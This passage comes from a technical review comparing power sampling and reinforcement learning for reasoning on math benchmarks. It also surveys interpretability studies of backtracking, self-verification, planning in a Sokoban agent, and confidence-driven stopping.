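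| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling achieved about 86% of GRPO's gain on MATH500 with no training and no checker. Low temperature alone achieved 67% and 54% of the gain, so much of the improvement comes from not sampling at temperature 1. We can learn little about reinforcement learning from the Phi results, because GRPO barely helped that model on MATH500 and made it worse on HumanEval, where the sampler led GRPO by 59.8 points.

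Karan and Du's measurements suggest that the two methods produce different distributions. When they scored the MATH500 outputs with the base model, GRPO's outputs clustered tightly at the highest likelihoods and the sampler's were more spread out. The sampler also had a higher pass@$k$ than GRPO for every $k$ above 1 and matched the base model at the largest $k$, so it gained accuracy without losing variety.

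The GRPO model's answers were also short for a reasoning model, averaging 671 tokens, compared with 600 for the base model and 679 for the sampler. Training had hardly lengthened its answers, so matching it does not show that sampling can reproduce a model that writes thousands of tokens.

The cost of power sampling rises steeply with length. Once the text has $k$ blocks of $B$ tokens, a cut at a random position regenerates $kB/2$ tokens on average. With $N$ proposals after each block, an output of $T$ tokens takes about

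$$\frac{N\,T^2}{4B}$$

generated tokens, or $NT/4B$ times the usual number. With 10 proposals, blocks of 192 and 679 tokens, this gives the factor of nearly nine mentioned earlier. With the same settings, a trace of 6,500 tokens would cost about 85 times as much as ordinary sampling.

### What simpler selection achieves

The sampler's gains could come from approximating the power distribution or just from favouring likely text. Talwar and colleagues, whose long chains got stuck at likely texts, distinguished between these explanations by testing selection rules that aren't designed to match the power distribution and by training a model to match it more closely than any sampler does.

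Sequential Monte Carlo, one of the samplers they examined, grows 64 partial solutions in parallel. It weights each one to correct for the difference between the target distribution and the one it was sampled from, and occasionally copies heavily weighted solutions and drops the others. At power 4, the weights became so uneven that after 64 tokens only about 8 of the 64 solutions still had meaningful weight. By the end, the remaining solutions came from only six different beginnings.

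Their simplest replacement runs 16 low-temperature samples. Every 64 tokens, it keeps the four most likely and copies them to get back to 16. Plain best-of-N finishes all the samples and picks the one with the highest average log-probability per token. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 in percent.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
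| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Best-of-N | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Keeping the likeliest every 64 tokens | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Trained to match the power distribution | collapsed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

Keeping the most likely partial solutions scores within a point of sequential Monte Carlo for every model, so the weights meant to steer sequential Monte Carlo towards the power distribution add very little to its score.

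For the last row, Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned each model with its own log-probability as the reward, an objective whose optimum is the power distribution. The Qwen2.5-7B base model collapsed into very short outputs. The exact power distribution should favour short text, and the samplers seem to avoid this collapse only because they never get close to their target. The instruction-tuned Qwen model already answered at a reasonable length, and for this model, matching the power distribution more closely gave the best results, including 41.0% on GPQA against 35.1% at low temperature. The power distribution can be a good target for some models, but it doesn't explain why the samplers work on base models.

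### Resampling at decision points

Karan and Du's sampler cuts the text at a uniformly random position and regenerates everything after it. If the method in a 3,000-token solution is chosen at token 60, only 2% of cuts come early enough to change it, so most proposals keep the same method and rewrite only its details.

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, choose cuts using the model's uncertainty about the next token. They measure it by the entropy $h_t$, which is high when many tokens are plausible, and look for places where it rises:

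$$\Delta_t=\max(0,\;h_t-h_{t-1}),\qquad P(\text{cut at }t)\propto\Delta_t^4$$

They use the rise in entropy because entropy often stays high for several tokens after a decision. The acceptance rule corrects for the uneven choice of cuts, so the target remains the power distribution.

To check whether the cuts fell at real decisions, they had GPT-5.6 Sol judge whether the solution could have taken a substantially different course from each cut. On MATH500, this was true of 19.6% of the new sampler's cuts, about three and a half times the 5.6% for random cuts.

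Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu compared their sampler with best-of-N on MATH500, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and about the same number of generated tokens for each method. The sampler scored 78.8%, while best-of-N scored 75.7% when sampling at temperature 1 and 74.4% at a low temperature. Revising a solution at the right places therefore seems to improve accuracy more than picking the likeliest of several finished attempts.

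*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) also resamples near uncertain tokens, and it skips any block in which the model was confident throughout. It restarts a few tokens before the uncertain one so that the model can approach the decision by a different route. The method is up to 12.6 times faster than the original sampler and had the best or joint best accuracy in five of nine comparisons. It omits the correction for uneven cuts and so only approximates its target, but this apparently does little harm.

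These samplers resemble a reasoning model that backtracks to an earlier choice. But they return to a choice because it was uncertain, whether or not an error followed, and they keep the revision only if it is likely enough under the base model.

### Why AIME gives a different answer

Zhang and colleagues ran Karan and Du's sampler at power 4 on their own base models. Every method had a limit of 8,192 tokens, and ordinary sampling used a temperature of 0.6. The comparison also includes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

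| Accuracy, % | Greedy | Temperature 0.6 | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
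| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

Each AIME year has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points and the small differences are weak evidence. Still, power sampling never clearly beats greedy decoding on AIME, and it always scores well below the trained model.

The most likely reason is that the base model's most probable answers are usually right on MATH-500 and usually wrong on AIME. Qwen3-4B is right 71% of the time on MATH-500 and about 10% of the time on AIME. Even on MATH-500, sharpening mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Over eight runs, the model solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling.

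Length is also a problem for the sampler, because sharpening favours short or predictable text, while the trained Qwen3-4B averages 6,504 tokens on AIME, twice as many as the base model. Repetitive loops are very predictable, and power sampling raised the share of AIME answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. It also raised the share with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, compared with about 86% for Karan and Du's Qwen models. Part of the gap arises because Karan and Du measured gains from sampling at temperature 1. Measured from low-temperature sampling, their sampler recovers 61% and 70% of the gain. The rest of the gap may arise because training changed the behaviour of Zhang and colleagues' model much more.

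The choice of baseline also explains an apparent success on AIME 2026. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu's sampler scored 8.7% with Qwen3-8B, about twice the 4.1% from sampling at temperature 1. But sampling at low temperature scored 7.5%, and that 1.2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

### Borrowing the trained model's choices

To find out what sharpening misses, Zhang and colleagues built a decoder that combines the base model with its trained version. It writes one token at a time:

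1. Both models read the question and everything written so far, and each computes its probabilities for the next token.
2. The decoder compares the two models' most probable tokens.
3. If these are the same, it draws the next token from the base model at temperature 0.6. If they differ, it writes the trained model's most probable token.
4. It adds the token to the text that both models read, and repeats until the answer ends or reaches 8,192 tokens.

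One AIME problem is to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2-xy-6y^2=0$. The equation factors into two families of solutions, with 51 pairs in one and 67 in the other. After the base model had added these to get 118, its most probable next token was the start of a new heading, but the trained model's was "Wait". The decoder wrote "Wait" and then checked whether the families overlap. They share the pair (0, 0), so the answer is 117. The base model wrote most of this check, but it failed the problem in all 16 of its own attempts. The decoder succeeded in 10 of 16 and the trained model in 15.

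On the 120 AIME problems, the base model scored 10.0%, the decoder 18.4% and the trained model 19.3%. The decoder recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% interval: 77% to 109%), although only about 4% of its tokens came from the trained model. On MATH-500, it recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models.

Replacing four percent of the tokens amounts to about 250 replacements per answer. In successful answers to problems the base model had always failed, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. The trained model also has to process every token to determine which ones to replace. Each replacement affects what the base model writes next, so the decoder's answers grew to 6,217 tokens, nearly the length of the trained model's.

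The paper's subtitle describes these as decisions "the base model would not make", which is too strong. A disagreement only means that the two models ranked different tokens first, and the base model may still have given the trained model's top token a substantial probability. Training mostly changed choices on which the base model was already uncertain. The base model's entropy predicted where training had changed the next-token probabilities most, scoring about 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

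But the base model's probabilities did not indicate which option to take. When Zhang and colleagues ran power sampling only at positions where they predicted a large change, accuracy stayed at 9.8%. This pattern fits the optimum for a right-or-wrong reward better than it fits the power distribution, which does not depend on correctness.

### The opening word and the word "Wait"

All the decoder's AIME answers began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", and changing nothing else, raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning. I would not put much weight on the exact figure, because forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%, and the base model's score varied by about two points between runs.

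Part of this effect may come from fixing the format. In 43% of the decoder's answers, "Alright" replaced "Assistant", which suggests that the base model was continuing the chat template instead of starting on the problem.

Later choices contribute more. Starting from "Alright" and using the base model's most likely token wherever the two models disagreed gave 14.7%. Using the trained model's most likely token at those points gave the full 18.4%, so most of the later gain comes from which token the decoder picks, and less from picking a most likely token instead of sampling at random.

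Zhang and colleagues then tried to imitate the later choices with fixed rules. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times, so one rule forced "Wait" whenever the base model started a new heading straight after a formula. Accuracy fell to 4.5%. Another rule forced "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens, which gave 6.3% accuracy. All 282 answers with six or more forced "Waits" were wrong.

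A "Wait" therefore has to come at the right moment to be useful. This fits the view that training mainly teaches a model when to use habits it already has. Venhoff and colleagues take that view in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), where they steered a base model towards reasoning. However, the rules tested here were crude, and pauses and openings made up only a few percent of the replacements. Nobody has yet run the decoder with only the trained model's "Waits", which would show how much the "Waits" matter.

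Even a well-timed "Wait" may not lead to a correction. On one geometry problem, the decoder's output placed the diagonals of a rhombus on the coordinate axes. The output then continued with "Wait, is that necessarily the case?" and correctly noted that the problem doesn't say so, but it kept the assumption and reached the wrong answer.

The decoder also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Picking one of the two models at random for each whole answer, with odds set to match the decoder's single-attempt accuracy, solved only 61.5%. The trained model's better choices can therefore be separated from its loss of variety, at least by running two models for every token.

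### Starting a solution and finishing it

A trained model might produce fewer kinds of solution because it no longer starts some of them or because it can no longer finish them. Zhou and Li distinguished these on Countdown, where a program can list every valid solution. They grouped solutions into families by their first number and operation. To make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, the family "4 ×" includes 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. The chance of solving a problem through family $b$ is then

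$$P(\text{solve through }b)=P(\text{start with }b)\times P(\text{finish}\mid\text{start with }b)$$

They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, and started the comparison at step 50 because the untrained model rarely produced output in a valid format. Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of all valid solutions that appeared in 320 samples fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. The step-275 model solved no problem that the step-50 model had missed in 320 attempts. In a public series of models trained with GRPO, the share of valid solutions found also fell, but by less, from 46.7% to 26.8%.

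Most of the change came at the start of the solution. Zhou and Li measured the probability the model assigned to valid, program-written solutions at steps 25 and 275 of the PPO run. Between those steps, each token before the first operation became about 90 times less likely on average, compared with only about 1.3 times for each token after it.

They then supplied the start of a solution, with a phrase such as "Let me try: 4 ×". The late model finished a solution in the chosen family 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% when it received no start. The step-50 model did so 11.3% of the time with the same help, so training had improved the model's ability to finish solutions that it rarely started. For 28 families that had disappeared from the late model's samples, it still finished 52.9% of attempts when given the first number and operation.

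The supplied starts always came from a solver that had confirmed they could lead to a solution. This is a considerable hint, because picking the first operation is a large part of the search on a puzzle this short. The experiment shows that the model can still complete the abandoned families, but not that it could have identified them as promising.

Reinforcement learning tends to neglect rare starts because it learns only from what the model samples. Suppose two families each succeed in 20% of the attempts that start with them, but the model starts with one in half its attempts and the other in 1%. In a group of eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is 57% through the common family and 1.6% through the rare one. The common family therefore earns reward far more often, despite having the same success rate.

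This doesn't show whether training works like power sampling, because sharpening would also change the opening most, where the model has the most options. The narrowing isn't inevitable either. Zhou and Li's PPO run had no penalty for moving away from the base model, and blending some of the step-50 weights back into the late model raised the share of solutions found from 11.1% to 15.2% with no loss of accuracy.

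### How much of the sampler view survives

Reinforcement learning on small models seems to work mostly by changing how often they write things they could already write. But the evidence comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, most of them trained for a few hundred steps. Their best AIME score after training is 28%, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero reached 77.9% on its AIME test. The trained Qwen3-4B probably also hit the token limit on some problems, since its outputs averaged 6,504 tokens and the limit was 8,192. Larger models with longer training and longer traces might gain abilities that these experiments could not detect.

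The narrower claim, that training turns a model into a power sampler of its base model, fails on AIME even for the small models. A more direct test than accuracy would compare the probabilities that the two models give to the same outputs. For outputs $y$ to one question, the power distribution predicts

$$\log\pi(y)=\alpha\log p(y)+\text{constant}$$

so a plot of one log-probability against the other should be a straight line with slope $\alpha$. The optimum for a right-or-wrong reward predicts two parallel lines with slope 1, and the line for correct answers should lie higher by $1/\beta$. Anyone with the weights of both models can make this plot.

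Even a perfect fit would describe only which outputs the trained model produces and how often. Karan and Du's sampler gets its MATH500 score by generating about nine times as much text as it keeps and comparing each revision with the previous one. The GRPO model gets a similar score by writing a single answer from left to right.

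## Circuits and activation directions behind backtracking and verification

A sampler and a reasoning model can get similar scores in very different ways, so researchers also look inside networks for the parts that make them backtrack, check and stop. The most complete account is of a small network that plays a box-pushing game and writes no text. In large reasoning models, researchers have found activation directions that change how often a model backtracks, but they know much less about what normally causes it to backtrack.

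### Probes, steering and ablation

At each token, the layers of a language model add their outputs to a shared list of numbers, thousands long, which can be treated as a vector $h$. To find a direction for backtracking, researchers can collect $h$ just before the model backtracks and at other points, then subtract the averages:

$$v=\text{mean}(h\mid\text{backtracks})-\text{mean}(h\mid\text{does not})$$

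A linear probe instead learns weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w\cdot h+b$ is positive in one case and negative in the other. To steer the model, researchers replace $h$ with $h+\alpha v$ while it generates text, and a negative $\alpha$ steers it in the opposite direction. To ablate a component, they set its output to zero and see what the model can no longer do.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the network may not use it. Steering shows that pushing the activations in some direction changes behaviour, although they may never move that way without intervention. Ablation shows that a behaviour depends on a component, but it may also depend on many others.

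### A network that plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the box-pushing game from the LinTree experiments, the player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network with 1.29 million parameters that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without being given a search program or a simulator of the game. The network lost 0.1 points per step and gained 1 for each box on a target and 10 for finishing the level.

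The network's memory has 96 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, which the paper calls path channels, the numbers encode future moves. A high value on a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will get a push to the right. A plan for one box is therefore a trail of high values across a few channels. The network builds it in five ways, which overlap in time:

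- **Starting:** it raises the values on a few squares next to each box and each target.
- **Extending:** one set of weights copies a high value one square further along the channel's direction, forward from the boxes, and another does so backward from the targets. Weaker weights copy values into the channel for a different direction, so paths turn mostly when they can't go straight.
- **Stopping:** walls and targets contribute negative values, which keep a path from running on through them.
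- **Pruning:** the extension weights also spread negative values, so an obstacle at one end of a path erases the steps leading to it.
- **Choosing:** when two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

Suppose a path runs right from a box for four squares and then hits a wall. The last square gets a negative value. The weights that normally build a path backward from a target carry this negative value to the third square and then the second. If another path leads down from the box, it soon has the higher value at the box's square and suppresses what remains of the first path. This is a form of backtracking in which the network erases the end of one path while the rest of the plan stays in place. Depth-first search, by contrast, returns to a stored state.

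Several interventions support this account. Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 path channels picked at random lowered it by 41.3%. When they changed the values in the box channels, the agent changed its move accordingly 86% of the time. After they multiplied the extension weights by 1.4, the network, which had trained on 10×10 boards, solved a 40×40 level. This result is especially good evidence because the account predicts that stronger extension should stabilise longer paths.

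### Whether this is a known algorithm

The closest textbook method is bidirectional search, which grows paths from the start and the goal until they meet. Each update extends every path by only a few squares, so the shortest connection usually forms first, much as in breadth-first search. This seems to be why the network favors short solutions. The path values do not shrink with length, even though every step reduces the reward, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

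Unlike A\* and Monte Carlo tree search, the network has no list of partial solutions and no known score for a whole plan. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used a probe to look for such a score and did not find one. The extra thinking time the network needed also did not track the number of states that A\* would examine. The researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. The suppression between directions that the 2025 paper found does compare partial paths, but only one square at a time. Whether that counts as search depends on how much of a plan a solver must evaluate at once.

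The 2025 paper describes the network as only partially reverse-engineered. The researchers found no pattern in 21 of the 96 channels. The extension weights they display are averages, and individual sets of weights deviate from the average pattern. They suggest that the network probably estimates its total future reward by counting the active squares in the path channels, but they have not confirmed this. They analyzed only one trained network in detail, although they found the main parts in four others.

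### Pacing

The Sokoban agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually within the first five moves of a level. Each step reduces its reward, so the circling would look like aimless wandering in a record of its moves. The 2024 paper gives good evidence that the agent does this to gain time to plan.

A probe that reads the plan from the activations scored 51% at the start of these circles, compared with 68% at matched moments elsewhere, so the agent tends to pace when its plan is poor. The plan then improved about 60% faster per step than at other times. When the researchers froze the game for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced each circle with an equal number of frozen steps, the agent then made the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new networks with a smaller penalty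 for waiting in place than for moving. As the penalty for waiting shrank, the agent waited more, but the total time it spent waiting or circling stayed about the same.

A reasoning model could in principle gain from idle-looking text in the same way, because each extra token gives the network another forward pass. Such text would look useless to anyone who extracted a search tree from the trace. But extra text is not always enough, since Llama did not improve when Gandhi and colleagues primed it with placeholder text.

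### How a Countdown model recognises a correct answer

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, looked for the parts of a language model that check an answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's recipe until all its traces had the same form. To make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, the model writes one combination after another and labels each "(not 28)" or "(this works)". The researchers therefore knew that each check took place just before the word "not" or "this".

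They first worked backward from the verdict. A probe at this point usually predicted with over 90% accuracy whether the model had found a solution. They then searched the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, for weights whose output pointed in the same direction as the probe. Some of these weights raised the probability of words such as "exactly" and "correctly", and others raised the probability of Chinese words for "failed" or "not enough". Setting the success-related weights to zero made the model less certain, but "this" remained its most probable next word after a correct answer, so these weights only partly determine the verdict.

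Lee and colleagues also worked forward from the prompt, which contains the target number. When the model had just written a correct result, 33 of its 576 attention heads put at least a tenth of their attention on that target. They call these previous-token heads because the heads attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token. When they disabled all 33, the model almost never accepted a correct solution.

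To find which of the 33 heads were needed for the check, Lee and colleagues ranked them by how strongly their weights activate the success-related weights, then disabled them one by one. In a test on 300 puzzles that the model had originally solved, disabling three heads, all in layer 17, was enough to make it label correct solutions as wrong and keep trying combinations indefinitely. The model therefore seems to check its work by comparing the latest result with the target in the prompt, with a match activating weights that favour "this works".

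This kind of check can't detect bad arithmetic. In the paper's example trace, the model writes that 40 − 14 − 20 is −10, when it is 6, and then correctly adds "not 28". If the mistake had given 28, the check would presumably have accepted it.

The three heads are part of a larger circuit. Lee and colleagues claim only to have found critical components, and other scoring rules picked different heads that also stopped the check when disabled. The base model has a similar mechanism. Given five worked examples in the prompt, it could follow the same format, and disabling its previous-token heads also disrupted its checks. Disabling only the three heads had a weaker effect in the base model, so reinforcement learning may have concentrated an existing mechanism in fewer heads.

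The result was less clear-cut in a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The smallest effective set that Lee and colleagues report had 351 heads, about 18% of the total. Even then, the model usually rejected the correct answer at first, then wrote "Wait", recalculated, and corrected itself. The model apparently has more than one way to check an answer. Countdown answers are also unusually easy to check because the prompt includes the target number, which most mathematics problems don't provide.

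### Correctness that a probe can read but steering cannot improve

A solver also has to judge unfinished work. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) studied this using ChainSearch, the version of Countdown with A\*-derived traces introduced earlier. They trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch, which was small enough for them to test every attention head. The traces mark each return to an earlier state with the word BACK.

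One label for the probes was whether the final expression was correct. The other was whether the target was still reachable from the current state without backtracking. In the paper's example, the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the target is 425. The paper treats 6 × 75 = 450 as a wrong turn that the solver must undo, but the target is still reachable from there, since 450 − (3 × 10 − 50/10) = 425. If the automatic labels contain similar mistakes, the results on reachability are less reliable, but those on final answers are unaffected.

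Probes could predict the final outcome better than chance from early in the trace, and by the end they scored about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. Nwadike and colleagues then tried to steer the model towards correct answers, using directions from probes, from differences between averages, and from a procedure that directly optimised the direction to make correct final answers more likely. None of these methods helped consistently. In tests on 256 problems, the best settings fixed five wrong answers and spoiled three or four right ones. Steering all the attention heads with probe directions fixed three and spoiled seven, and steering more often mainly spoiled more right answers.

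So few answers changed that the test could miss a benefit of a point or two. A simpler reason to expect little improvement is that a signal that the current line is correct does not contain the next correct move, so amplifying it might make the model more likely to accept a bad line. Lee and colleagues saw something like this when they steered their Countdown model along the probe's directions and it wrote that it had found a solution when it had not. A correctness signal could still affect when a model backtracks. Steering did change how often the ChainSearch model wrote BACK, but its reasoning did not consistently improve.

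### What training adds to the base model

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found an activation direction that is present before reasoning training but triggers backtracking only afterwards. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek's distilled version, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's written traces rather than from reward.

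Ward and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark the backtracking sentences in 300 of the reasoning model's traces. They ran the reasoning model and the base model on these traces and recorded activations in layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. From these they subtracted the average activation across the traces, which gave one direction per model. The two directions were similar, with a cosine of about 0.74, where 1 means identical. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but neither direction had this effect in the base model.

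Ward and colleagues think the direction represents a concept more abstract than particular words, and that reasoning training connected this concept to backtracking. The direction's direct effect on the output favours no backtracking words, so it does not simply make "wait" more probable. One possibility is that the base model, when processing another model's trace, could detect that the text was about to change course.

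This direction is only part of the mechanism. It is active through much of an ordinary trace, often with no backtracking nearby, and the model sometimes backtracks when it is inactive. Adding a small amount of it to the activations had little effect, which suggests that several signals normally act together. Adding random noise also made the model write "wait" somewhat more often, though less than adding the direction did.

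Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested a broader claim by trying to rebuild the reasoning model's behaviour inside its base model. They used activation patterns to sort the sentences in each reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 categories, then trained one steering vector per category in the base model. Like the decoder in the previous section, their hybrid has both models predict each token and intervenes only where they disagree. It then uses the reasoning model's activations to pick the best-fitting category and adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, and the base model writes the next token.

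The table shows the percentage of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model that the hybrid closed. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and the last column gives results on a separate set of problems from the MATH dataset.

| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 83.0 | 95.3 | 107.4 |
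| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 71.3 | 82.7 | 88.3 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 87.8 | 49.7 | 49.1 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 93.6 | 59.8 | 49.2 |
| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 31.8 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 29.1 | 14.3 | 16.3 |

The average is about 76% for the models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper reports 11% for the others, which matches their average only if QwQ-32B is included. The four purely distilled models average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation adds new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may be worse at capturing what distillation changes.

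The conclusion is best supported for small models and easy problems. For the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid closed only 49% to 60% of the gap on the harder problems. The earlier decoder, which used the trained model's tokens, recovered at least 87% of the gain on MATH-500, though with different models. Training may therefore also add some knowledge of what to write, beyond the choice of category.

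The choice of vector matters. In tests on two of the pairs, picking the category at random cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model. But the hybrid gets more help than the word "when" suggests, because a fully trained reasoning model processes every token and determines where to intervene. Steering could in principle also supply answers, since 50 choices among 15 vectors can encode about 195 bits. Venhoff and colleagues argue that it can't, because it applies only a few vectors to 5% to 12% of tokens. That sparsity doesn't rule it out, though there is no sign that the vectors work as such a code.

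The categories cover reasoning behaviours in general, including calculation, so these results don't say how much of the gain comes from backtracking.

### Confidence and the decision to stop

In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) focused on the moment after a model proposes an answer, when it either stops or keeps checking. They collected about 9,400 traces on mathematics, science and general knowledge from Olmo 3 32B, Qwen3 32B and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

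Across all traces, the models proposed an answer about eight times on average, although about 87% of the traces contained only one distinct answer. In traces with one distinct answer, Olmo averaged 8.6 proposals, Qwen 6.0 and the distilled model 4.7. At least half of the proposals before the last one were immediately followed by a word such as "Wait" or "But", compared with about 2% or fewer of the final proposals.

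To build a confidence direction, Cheng and colleagues interrupted the trace after a proposal and added an unfinished sentence in which the model rates its confidence from 0 to 9. They calculated each rating as the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. They took 100 proposals with ratings above the median and 100 below it, and used the difference between the two groups' average activations at the end of the added sentence as the direction. Within each model, directions from different sets of problems were nearly the same, with cosine similarities of at least 0.85.

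For comparison, they built a commitment direction by subtracting the average activation at earlier proposals from the average at final ones. They then added each direction to the activations at a single token, with positive and negative signs. The table shows how much the two results differed.

| Difference between positive and negative steering | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of backtracking, confidence direction | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
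| Probability of backtracking, commitment direction | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Stated confidence (0–9), confidence direction | 4.7 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Stated confidence (0–9), commitment direction | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction controlled backtracking about as well as the commitment direction, which was built for that purpose, but the commitment direction barely changed stated confidence. The two directions are almost unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.03 in the layers where confidence steering works best. The commitment direction seems to act closer to the output. Its negative side promotes words such as "However" and "But", and in Olmo its positive side promotes the marker that ends the reasoning. The confidence direction corresponds to words such as "flawless" and "questionable".

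This one-way transfer would be expected if confidence influences the decision to backtrack and that decision then determines the word, because changing a later step in the chain would not alter the earlier ones. But the same result could arise if the commitment direction mostly captured the choice of the next word, so the evidence for the chain is only suggestive.

In longer interventions, Cheng and colleagues continued traces from earlier proposals and steered every new token. Steering toward more confidence removed an average of 1,323 tokens and 4.2 further proposals, while steering toward less confidence added 2,511 tokens and 4.8 proposals. Accuracy changed little, partly because they had selected steering strengths that kept it stable.

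Steering weakly from the first token shortened traces by 8% to 20% but lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. The largest loss was on AIME 2026, where Olmo fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, a difference of about six of 120 traces. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering avoided most of the average loss but shortened traces by only 3% to 10%. This fits the idea that backtracking is most useful early, before the model has settled on an approach, although a difference of six traces is not much evidence.

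Confident text can also make a model stop. Cheng and colleagues appended a sentence expressing confidence in the answer after proposals that would have led to backtracking. This raised the chance that the model would finish within 128 tokens by 16 to 44 percentage points, while steering a single token raised it by 10 to 26 points. A neutral sentence repeating the answer raised it by 6 to 24 points, so part of the effect comes from the repetition. Steering was much better than the confident sentence at preventing an immediate "Wait".

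### Does the model stop at a confidence threshold?

These results suggest a simple stopping rule. If $c_t$ is the model's confidence at its $t$-th proposal, the model would stop at the first proposal where

$$c_t\ge\theta$$

for some fixed threshold $\theta$. Raising confidence would then shorten the trace and lowering it would lengthen it, as Cheng and colleagues found. The rule would also explain why a model proposes the same answer eight times: each check would add a little confidence until the total passed the threshold.

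Under this rule, final proposals should have clearly higher confidence than earlier ones, but their stated confidence is only slightly higher. Stated confidence had a correlation with stopping of only 0.15 across all proposals and 0.22 within single traces. Because most proposals are not final, even a perfect ranking would reach only 0.59 and 0.57, but the observed correlations are far below those limits. Some of the weakness may come from the rating scale. Steering towards confidence raised the ratings by only about one point, so many were probably near 9 already and had little room to rise before the model stopped.

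In two of the models, the activations fit the rule better than stated confidence did. Cheng and colleagues measured how far each proposal's activations pointed along the confidence direction, in a test set where half the proposals were final. This measure's correlation with stopping was 0.49 for Olmo and 0.64 for Qwen, compared with 0.33 and 0.26 for stated confidence. The highest possible value was 0.87. In traces with wrong answers, stated confidence hardly correlated with stopping, but the activation measure still correlated with it, so an internal signal can track the decision to stop even when the model's answer is wrong.

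In the distilled model, the internal measure did not correlate with stopping, but it did correlate with the probability of a backtracking word. Olmo and Qwen had gone through RLVR, so reinforcement learning may link confidence to stopping. Three models are too few to tell, and Cheng and colleagues suggest tracking the direction across the stages of training.

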